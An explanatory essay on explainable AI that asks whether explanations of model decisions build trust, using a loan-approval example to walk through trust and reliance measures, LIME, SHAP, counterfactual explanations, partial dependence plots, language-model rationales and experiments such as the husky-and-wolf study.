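# Do explanations of AI decisions build trust or only inform?

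## What an AI explanation is and what it means to trust a model

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods for explaining how an AI model reached an output or how it behaves in general. Many AI models make predictions through calculations that nobody can follow, and researchers have long promoted explanations as a way to earn users' trust in these models. There is disagreement about whether explanations build trust and whether more trust is desirable.

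A loan officer, for example, reads an application with eleven entries, including the applicant's income, the loan amount and whether the applicant has a credit history. The officer is inclined to approve it, but then sees a model's recommendation to refuse. Next to the recommendation is a bar chart of reasons, in which the longest bar, for credit history, points towards refusal. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people much the same task. Each person first judged the applicant without the model, then saw its prediction and whatever explanations their group received, and could change their decision.

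The chart may make the model look competent, so that the officer defers to the model on this file and the next. It may give the officer accurate information about the model without changing the decision. It may mislead the officer, either because credit history had little to do with the model's output or because a tidy reason makes a wrong refusal easier to accept. Or it may expose a mistake. For example, the officer may know that the bank filed this applicant's credit record under a former surname, see that the model treats the record as missing, and approve the loan. Deferring to the model gives the better decision when the model is right and the officer is wrong.

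The chart is sometimes passive information, meaning that the officer reads it but does nothing different as a result and cannot ask the model further questions.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The officer needs a chart because the model itself is hard to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two reasons why a model can be a "black box". Some models are too complicated for anyone to understand, and neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of calculation, are the usual example. Other models are secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, but judging by its documentation, people could understand it well enough if its developer published the formula.

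Rudin compares COMPAS with a model short enough to state in full. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm found these rules in the data, so the model is a product of machine learning, as a neural network is, but anyone can work out its predictions by hand.

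Lipton (2016) discusses roughly this test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where a model is readable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the test, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they pass. A model's type doesn't guarantee that it is readable, because, as Lipton points out, a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

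A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation of a model's behaviour after training, without changing the model. The explanation might be the officer's bar chart (a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for one prediction), a statement of what change to the application would have reversed the advice, or a paragraph of prose. Such methods appeal to Lipton because they let people interpret an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy. Rudin objects that the explanation is in effect a second model, and that it cannot match the original everywhere, since if it did nobody would need the original. The officer therefore has to decide whether to believe the chart before using it to judge the advice. Where a readable model predicts equally well, Rudin would use it instead of explaining an opaque one.

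This option is practical in lending. Lipton notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a method based on a weighted sum of the inputs, and cites interpretability as a reason. In 2018 FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default from a dataset with 23 features, each meaningful by itself. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), a response to that challenge, reports that most algorithms, including interpretable ones, perform almost the same on this kind of data. Its model combines the features into a handful of subscores and then combines those. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) adds short explanations of individual decisions that are simpler than the model but consistent with it.

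A bank with a clean table of data on its applicants may not need an opaque model. For images, however, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning greatly improves performance and that it is much harder even to define what a readable model would be.

FICO asked for explanations of the whole model (global explanations) as well as of single predictions (local explanations), and the officer could easily mistake one for the other. The bar chart is a local explanation. It shows that credit history counted heavily against this applicant, but not how the model treats credit history across all applicants. An auditor checking whether the bank's model is sound would need a global explanation, while an applicant who wants to know why the bank said no would need a local one.

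### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a feeling and an action. Most of this research starts from the definition by Lee and See (2004) in *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on studies of pilots, plant operators and other users of automatic systems. They define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what the person then does. For the loan officer, that means following the advice or not.

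Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the reverse case, in which a client does not trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. This definition brings trust closer to action, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which uses it, still treats reliance as separate. Experiments usually measure trust by questionnaire, and the answers match people's behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance and their tendency to follow the AI's advice was 0.425.

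A model is trustworthy for a given task if it can do that task, whatever anyone feels about it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, insist that researchers name the task, which they call a contract. A credit model might be trustworthy for ranking applicants by risk of default but not for treating two groups of applicants alike. The paper also treats risk as necessary for trust. In one of its examples, a loan officer who relies on a wrong score may lend to a borrower who defaults. An experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where they have nothing to lose, therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

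Their most useful distinction is between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the officer trusts the credit model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, so the model may well be good. But the officer's trust is unwarranted, because it would survive if the model got worse. Researchers can test for this by measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The more users' trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

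Distrust can be warranted in the same sense, when the model's inability to do the job causes it. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, an explanation therefore succeeds if it lowers the officer's trust in a bad model, just as it does if it raises trust in a good one. The first result would look like a failure in a study that checks only whether trust ratings went up.

Lee and See call this match between trust and capability calibration, and they give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works)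 and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation mostly gives information about process. A loan officer who has seen how the model's advice turned out on several hundred past loans knows something about its performance that the bar chart does not show.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

For a single decision, appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues record a person's decision before showing the advice, and leave out every case where the person and the AI already agree. They object to simply counting how often people correctly follow or override the advice, because that count includes cases in which the advice changed nothing because the person had already reached the same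 answer.

Two measures remain. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) applies when the person starts wrong and receives correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) when the person starts right and receives wrong advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{wrong starts with correct advice}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct decisions kept}}{\text{right starts with wrong advice}}$$

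Each score runs from 0 to 1. Scoring 1 on both is the ideal, but Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach it, partly because some AI errors are random and people have no way to recognise them.

Suppose the loan officer and the model disagree on 20 files. In 10 of them the officer starts wrong and the model is right, and the officer switches 8 times, so RAIR is 0.8. In the other 10 the officer starts right and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the original decision 3 times, so RSR is 0.3. The officer can hardly tell the model's good advice from its bad, following the good 8 times in 10 and the bad 7 times in 10. The advice raises the officer's correct decisions only from 10 to 11 out of 20. If the officer also gave the model high marks on a trust questionnaire, anyone who saw only those marks and the RAIR would think the partnership a success, because neither measure counts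 the seven correct decisions the officer abandoned.

Adding RAIR and RSR makes this easy to spot. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who gives way at the same rate *p* whether the advice is right or wrong has a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*, so the sum is always 1, whereas the officer's is 1.1.

The same sum helps interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The highlights raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, well within chance. In the prediction-only group, RAIR and RSR add up to 1.01, which means that people gave way to right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate and mostly kept their own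 opinion. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR in that group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. With the highlights, the sum is 1.08, a small gain in telling right advice from wrong, but trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale.

When most AI advice is correct, people who follow more of it will score better, so a single overall score can hide whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the paper reports no evidence that the explanations helped anyone distinguish correct advice from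 incorrect.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Accuracy of the final decision was a more common measure than either, but it does not show whether a person was right because of the advice or despite it.

Researchers also disagree about how explanations affect the people who read them, and four views recur. The most hopeful is that explanations build trust, because people who can see a model's reasons are more willing to accept its advice and have better grounds for doing so. A second view is that explanations inform people but change little, so people learn something about the model but decide much as they would have with the prediction alone. Others think that explanations persuade, because a plausible reason makes advice more convincing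 whether the advice is right or wrong. The last view is that explanations help only when users can ask the model questions, change its inputs or correct it.

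## How explanation methods turn a model into something a person can read

How people use an explanation depends partly on what it contains. The loan officer might want to know why the model refused this applicant, what would have changed the result, or how the model treats missed payments in general. No single method answers all three questions, so He and colleagues gave participants in their loan experiment several methods, each matched to a different kind of question.

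A small model makes the differences between the methods easy to see. Suppose that a bank scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.5 \times \text{years in job}$$

where income is in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant who earns 30,000, has missed two payments and has spent four years in the same job scores 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment, has also spent four years in the job, and scores 7. Nobody needs an explanation method for a model this short, but anyone can check a method's output against the formula.

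### Fitting a simple model around one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, because it only needs to feed in inputs and read off outputs. It has five steps:

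1. Describe the case as a list of pieces that a person can understand, such as the words in a document, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off random pieces.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few pieces, to the results, and show its weights to the user as a bar chart.

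In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that solves

$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the original model, *x* is the case, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is that copy's list of ones and zeros. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the case, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any *g* that uses more than *K* pieces, so the chart never has more than *K* bars.

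In the loan example, switching off a value means replacing it with the average applicant's. The applicant would score 4 with the average income, 5 with the average number of missed payments, and 7 with both. Switching off years in the job changes nothing, because the applicant is already average there. One weighted sum fits all of these results. It starts at 7 and subtracts 2 for the applicant's own income and 3 for their own missed payments. The officer sees these two subtractions as two bars. The fit is exact because the bank's formula is itself a weighted sum.

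Most models that need explaining are not weighted sums. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will fit well if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, but they point out that the program can measure the misfit on the altered copies and show it to the user. Without that measure, the user can't tell from the chart whether the fit is good. Limiting the chart to *K* bars also simplifies the model. A user can read six or ten bars, but a document classifier may draw a little evidence from several hundred words, and the chart leaves most of them out.

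Even a short list of words can reveal a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's bars for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify other texts, and the accuracy figure did not reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether ordinary users could spot such faults, and their experiment became a main support for the view that explanations build trust.

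For a photograph, the pieces are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out random patches instead of removing words. The user sees the picture with the influential patches highlighted, which is one kind of heatmap. When an image network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. Other methods use the network's equations to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colour the pixels accordingly, so they don't need altered copies of the picture.

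A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part did. When a heatmap highlights the lower left lung on a chest X-ray, a radiologist cannot tell from it whether the model responded to a shadow, an edge or a mark left by the scanner. Some properties also belong to the whole image rather than to any one patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as retro, which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of particular patches.

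### Sharing out the credit

LIME's bars depend on settings such as σ. Lundberg and Lee (2017) object in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's designers chose these settings by rule of thumb. Their method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains the analogy. The players are the applicant's feature values, the game is the prediction for this applicant, and the payout is that prediction minus the average prediction.

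Each feature's credit is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* becomes known as well. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore averages the change from revealing feature *i* over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

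Before we know anything about the loan applicant, the expected score is the average, 7. Learning the applicant's income lowers it to 5, learning of the missed payments lowers it to 2, and learning the years in the job doesn't change it. If we learn of the missed payments first, the expected score falls from 7 to 4, and income then lowers it to 2. In either order, income lowers the score by 2 points and missed payments lower it by 3. Lundberg and Lee give the general rule: when the score is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's credit is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

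| Feature | Weight | Applicant minus average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Years in job | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to −5, the gap between the average score and the applicant's. Years in the job count in the bank's formula, and this applicant's four years contribute 2 points. The credit in the last row is 0 only because the average applicant also has four years. An officer could easily misread that 0, which the chart shows as no bar, to mean that years in the job don't matter. Two more years would raise the score to 3 and reverse the decision.

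Lundberg and Lee base their case for SHAP on three properties. The credits given to the features must add up to the output (local accuracy), a feature that is absent must get no credit (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its credit must not fall (consistency). They prove that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency. The proof shows how to divide the credit if someone accepts the three conditions, but not that a division of credit is what the officer needs.

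Calculating SHAP values exactly means considering every group of features, and each added feature doubles the number of groups. The loan application in He and colleagues' experiment has eleven entries, which makes 2,048 groups. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values. One version runs LIME's regression with different weights, which Lundberg and Lee derived for this purpose.

The program must also have a way to treat a feature as unknown, since most models cannot run with a blank entry. A common solution is to fill the blank with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. If high earners rarely miss payments, the program will then score some applicants the bank would hardly ever see, such as high earners who often miss payments. The alternative is to fill in only values that fit with what is already known, but the credits then depend on the data as well as on the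 model. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the example of a model that adds two features and then adds a multiple of their product. If that multiple is 2 and both features equal 1, each feature gets a credit of 2 when the features are uncorrelated and 1.5 when their correlation is 0.5, even though the model and the case are the same.

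### When two features act together

So far, each feature has affected the score separately. Suppose the bank also subtracts 4 points from anyone who earns less than 35,000 and has missed more than one payment. The applicant's score falls from 2 to −2, while the average applicant still scores 7.

The order in which the features are revealed now matters. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the average applicant's value for any feature that is still unknown. If income is revealed first, it subtracts 2 points, and the missed payments then subtract 7 because they trigger the penalty. If the missed payments are revealed first, they subtract 3 points and income then subtracts 6. The averages are −4 for income and −5 for missed payments, and each includes half of the penalty. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general rule that the Shapley value splits the effect of an interaction evenly among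 the features that take part in it.

The officer sees credits of −4, −5 and 0. A second bank has no penalty and uses the formula 4 × income − 5 × missed payments + 0.5 × years in job − 6. It also gives the applicant −2 and the average applicant 7, and its chart for this applicant is identical. But the two banks would respond differently to the same change:

| Change to the application | Score at the first bank | Score at the second bank |
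|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Income of 40,000 | 4 | 2 |
| One missed payment fewer | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

An officer's advice to come back when earning 40,000 would work at the first bank, but at the second the applicant would still fall short of 3. The chart doesn't distinguish the two banks. At the first bank, either change removes the whole penalty, so income alone is worth 6 points and the missed payment alone 7, but the two together are worth only 9. A list with one number for each feature can't show this overlap.

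The same problem appears in more abstract examples. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the model *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃, where the features are independent and average 0. When all three features equal 1, they get equal credit, although changing *X*₂ or *X*₃ has twice the effect of changing *X*₁ by the same amount. In an example from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), every feature gets the same share of the output whatever its own value is, so the chart doesn't help a reader tell the features apart.

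*Shapley Sets* proposes giving features that interact a single joint credit. For the loan applicant, that would mean one bar for income and missed payments together, which is accurate but no longer shows how much each contributed. Another option is to give every interaction its own credit. With eleven features there are 55 pairs, so the officer would have 66 numbers to read instead of 11. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also explains that once interactions get credits, the usual conditions no longer single out one way of dividing the credit, so somebody has to choose among several.

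### The smallest change that flips the decision

A refused applicant may care less about how much credit each input gets for the decision than about what would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which name some inputs and the values that would have produced a different output if everything else had stayed the same, ideally changing as little as possible. In the paper's example, a bank tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

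Finding one is a search. The program looks for an altered case *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where *y′* is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing that target and the second penalises moving away from the real case. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies, so a change of 5,000 in income counts for less among customers whose incomes differ widely. Adding up absolute changes, as this formula does, also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes for a short sentence.

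Under the bank's original formula, without the penalty, the refused applicant needs one more point. Earning 35,000 or spending two more years in the job would add that point, and one fewer missed payment would add three. An unrestricted search would propose 1⅔ missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they explained a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 until they restricted it to 0 and 1. The search also produced a student with a grade average of −1.6 when they used their first, cruder distance measure.

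Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure. If incomes at the bank typically vary by 10,000, missed payments by one and time in a job by one year, the three changes have distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the applicant hears about income. If incomes typically vary by only 2,000, the income change has a distance of 2.5 and the applicant hears about the missed payment instead, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but one who knows that it decided the matter has a reason to check whether the bank recorded it correctly.

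The phrase "if everything else had stayed the same" can also mislead. Suppose the applicant takes the advice about income and finds a new job at 35,000. Years in the job drop to 0, so the score is 7 − 6 + 0 = 1 and the bank refuses again. The applicant would need 45,000 in a new job. Wachter and colleagues suggest working out changes in income and career together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic future. They don't require a full causal model of how an applicant's circumstances affect one another, because they consider such models hard to build and even harder to explain to the public.

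A counterfactual is easy to read because it leaves out nearly everything. It can show that a feature mattered, but a feature's absence from it doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. For the law students, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race, which revealed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not include a change of race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race played no part in those students' scores.

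A counterfactual explanation can give more information by reporting a range. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared single-point counterfactuals with intervals, such as "any income of 35,000 or more" in the loan example. In the experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Those who saw intervals came closer to the true prices than those who saw no explanation, while single-point counterfactuals and importance scores brought no significant gain. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the result is only limited evidence that intervals work better than single points. No kind of explanation helped when people later had to predict the model's own price for a house.

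Similar examples leave even more for the reader to work out. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes them as cases from the data that resemble the current one and received a similar output from the model. The officer might see a past applicant who earned 31,000, had missed two payments, had three years in the job and was also refused, with a score of 1.7. This needs no arithmetic and suits people who already reason from past files. But the two applicants are similar in every respect, so the officer cannot tell which similarity led to the refusals. A nearly identical applicant who was approved would help more, because the officer would have few differences to consider. As with counterfactuals, somebody has to decide how to measure similarity, and a different measure brings up different files.

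### Averages over all applicants

The auditor needs a global explanation, and a common one is the partial dependence plot, which can show how the model treats income. To find its value at an income of 30,000, the program sets every applicant's income to 30,000, leaves their other entries alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. It repeats this for other incomes and joins the points. In symbols,

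$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{f}\big(x_S,\, x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

where *x*ₛ is the feature in question and the other term in the bracket stands for applicant *i*'s real values on everything else. For the bank's original formula the plot is a straight line through 5 at an income of 30,000 and 7 at 40,000. It shows the auditor correctly that each extra 10,000 adds 2 points.

*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of the same textbook, cautions that the plot shows how changing an input affects the model's prediction, which is not necessarily how it would affect the outcome in the real world. If the plotted line rises with income, that does not show that a pay rise would make anyone more likely to repay. The plot also averages predictions for people who are very unlikely to exist. If a model predicts walking speed from height and weight, the plot's value at a height of two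 metres may include people of that height who weigh less than 50 kilograms.

The bigger problem is that an average can hide differences between applicants. If the 4-point penalty applies again and a quarter of applicants have missed more than one payment, the plot shows an extra drop of 1 point for incomes below 35,000, although a quarter of applicants would lose 4 points and the rest would lose none. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated a more extreme case, with 1,000 observations in which one feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it by the same amount for the others, depending on a third quantity. When they fitted a model to these data, the partial dependence plot was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter.

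Their remedy is to draw a separate curve for every case as well as the average. In the simulation, these individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. In data on Boston neighbourhoods, the average curve for the age of homes was also nearly flat, but the individual curves showed that the model predicted higher prices for older homes in neighbourhoods where homes had many rooms and lower prices where they had few. The auditor then has to interpret hundreds of overlapping lines. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, still recommends partial dependence plots, but alongside the individual curves or separate plots for subgroups.

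### How data scientists misread the charts

All these methods depend on the reader understanding the result. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build models for a living do. About half the participants used SHAP charts, and the others used charts from a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up one curve for each feature.

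Researchers first watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had planted six problems in the data. For one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the charts spike at that age. Four of the eleven remarked on the spike. One saw it and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". For another problem, they included education twice under different names, which split its importance between two bars, and three people noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

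Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave them a tutorial on the tool. They asked what the score axis on the chart for a single prediction represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately, another 16.4% were partly right, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The question was demanding, since someone who cannot define an axis may still see which bar is longest.

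In another part of the survey, about half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the true charts, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

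Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which suggests that the charts are part of the problem and that better ones would help. Kaur and colleagues studied the 2020 versions of two tools, and all their participants had experience that a loan officer would probably lack.

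### Rationales written by language models

Anyone can follow a written rationale, which has no axes or scores to interpret. The officer reads that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income is modest and two missed payments suggest difficulty in keeping up. A sentence can also describe an interaction, such as a low income counting for more because of the missed payments, which a bar chart has no place to show.

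But a language model produces its explanation differently from the methods described so far. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual searches and partial dependence plots all run the model on chosen inputs and use the outputs to calculate a summary of what it did, though the summary may be poor. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. When someone asks it why it refused a loan, it writes the answer the same way, producing words that fit the application, the decision and the question. No step in this process retrieves the calculation that led to the refusal and reports it.

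The rationale may still be right, because the same network produced both the decision and the reasons and may have used the same information for both. If the network writes out its reasoning before it decides, that text becomes part of the input to the decision and can influence it, but so can factors that the text never mentions. The way a rationale is produced therefore doesn't guarantee that it is true, and researchers have to test whether it matches the model's behaviour.

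Language models can also put the results of other methods into words. In one version of He and colleagues' loan experiment, people could chat with an assistant run by language-model agents, which based their answers on the output of methods such as SHAP. The numbers come from a calculation on the loan model and the language model supplies only the wording, so a user who doubts the wording can compare it with the numbers. The two kinds of text may look the same on screen, so the officer needs to know which one it is.

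Suppose the officer reads a paragraph saying that the bank refused the applicant because of missed payments and a short time in the current job. This is wrong according to the bank's formula, though it sounds sensible. The applicant's four years in the job are average and took off no points, while the low income, which took off 2, is not mentioned. The officer has no total to check the paragraph against. SHAP credits must add up to the 5 points between 7 and 2, so the officer could see that missed payments account for only 3 of them and that something has been left out.

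## The view that explanations build trust

Few people would follow a colleague who recommended refusing a loan but would not say why. The view that explanations build trust applies the same caution to models. A loan officer who cannot see the basis for a model's recommendation cannot tell whether it reflects something real about the applicant or an accident of the data, so the officer has good reason to hesitate. If the officer can read the basis and it is sound, that reason disappears, and the bank benefits from a model that its staff would otherwise ignore.

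In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people will not use a model they do not trust, and that how far they trust it depends on how well they understand its behaviour. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list lets a doctor apply their own knowledge of flu, which the prediction alone does not allow.

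Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that accuracy figures alone are not enough to justify trust. In a medical dataset that they cite, patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. A model that used the ID number would score well on unseen records from the same dataset but fail on new patients. A doctor who saw the ID number in the list of reasons would rightly stop trusting the model. On this view, explanations should lower trust in some models and raise it in others. Ribeiro and colleagues expect these benefits only from explanations that are faithful to the model and that people can understand.

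### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), its goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One intended user was an intelligence analyst deciding which recommendations to pursue from software that often raises false alarms. Another was an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Both would do badly if they always trusted the system or never trusted it.

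The programme defined appropriate trust as a user knowing when to trust the system and when not to. In the psychology team's model, an explanation may at first produce either trust or mistrust, which appropriate trust may later replace. But Gunning and Aha depart from this definition when they write that the teams were assessing how well explanations "improve" user trust, and when they expect one team's interface to create trust in automation.

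About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Matt Turek, who took over as its manager in 2019, lists the main lessons in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them, and that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. The second lesson is closer to what DARPA wanted, since users may prefer explanations without being any better at spotting mistakes. The slides give no figures for either lesson.

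### Huskies, wolves and snow

To test whether explanations expose a bad model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and on 60 further photographs it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

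The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the students' reasoning and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

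| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also had other guesses. Afterwards, the students were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

In one of the founding experiments for the view that explanations build trust, explanations justifiably reduced it. The original claim was that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones.

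The experiment supports only half of that claim, because it included no good classifier. If explanations had made the students more suspicious of any model, the results would have looked the same. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted it. A loan officer who sees a long bar for credit history has no obvious sign that something is wrong.

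Another experiment in the same paper did compare a better model with a worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues took their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on quirks of the newsgroup collection, and trained a second version on data with many of those quirks removed. The original looked better on unseen newsgroup posts, where it got 94.0% right and the second version got 88.6%. But on web pages about the two subjects, the original got only 57.3% right, while the second version got 69.0%. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, compared the two classifiers' explanations for a handful of documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

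The researchers tried four ways of producing the explanations and choosing the documents, with 100 people for each. People were good at picking the better classifier with all four. Anyone who went by the newsgroup accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. But everyone saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

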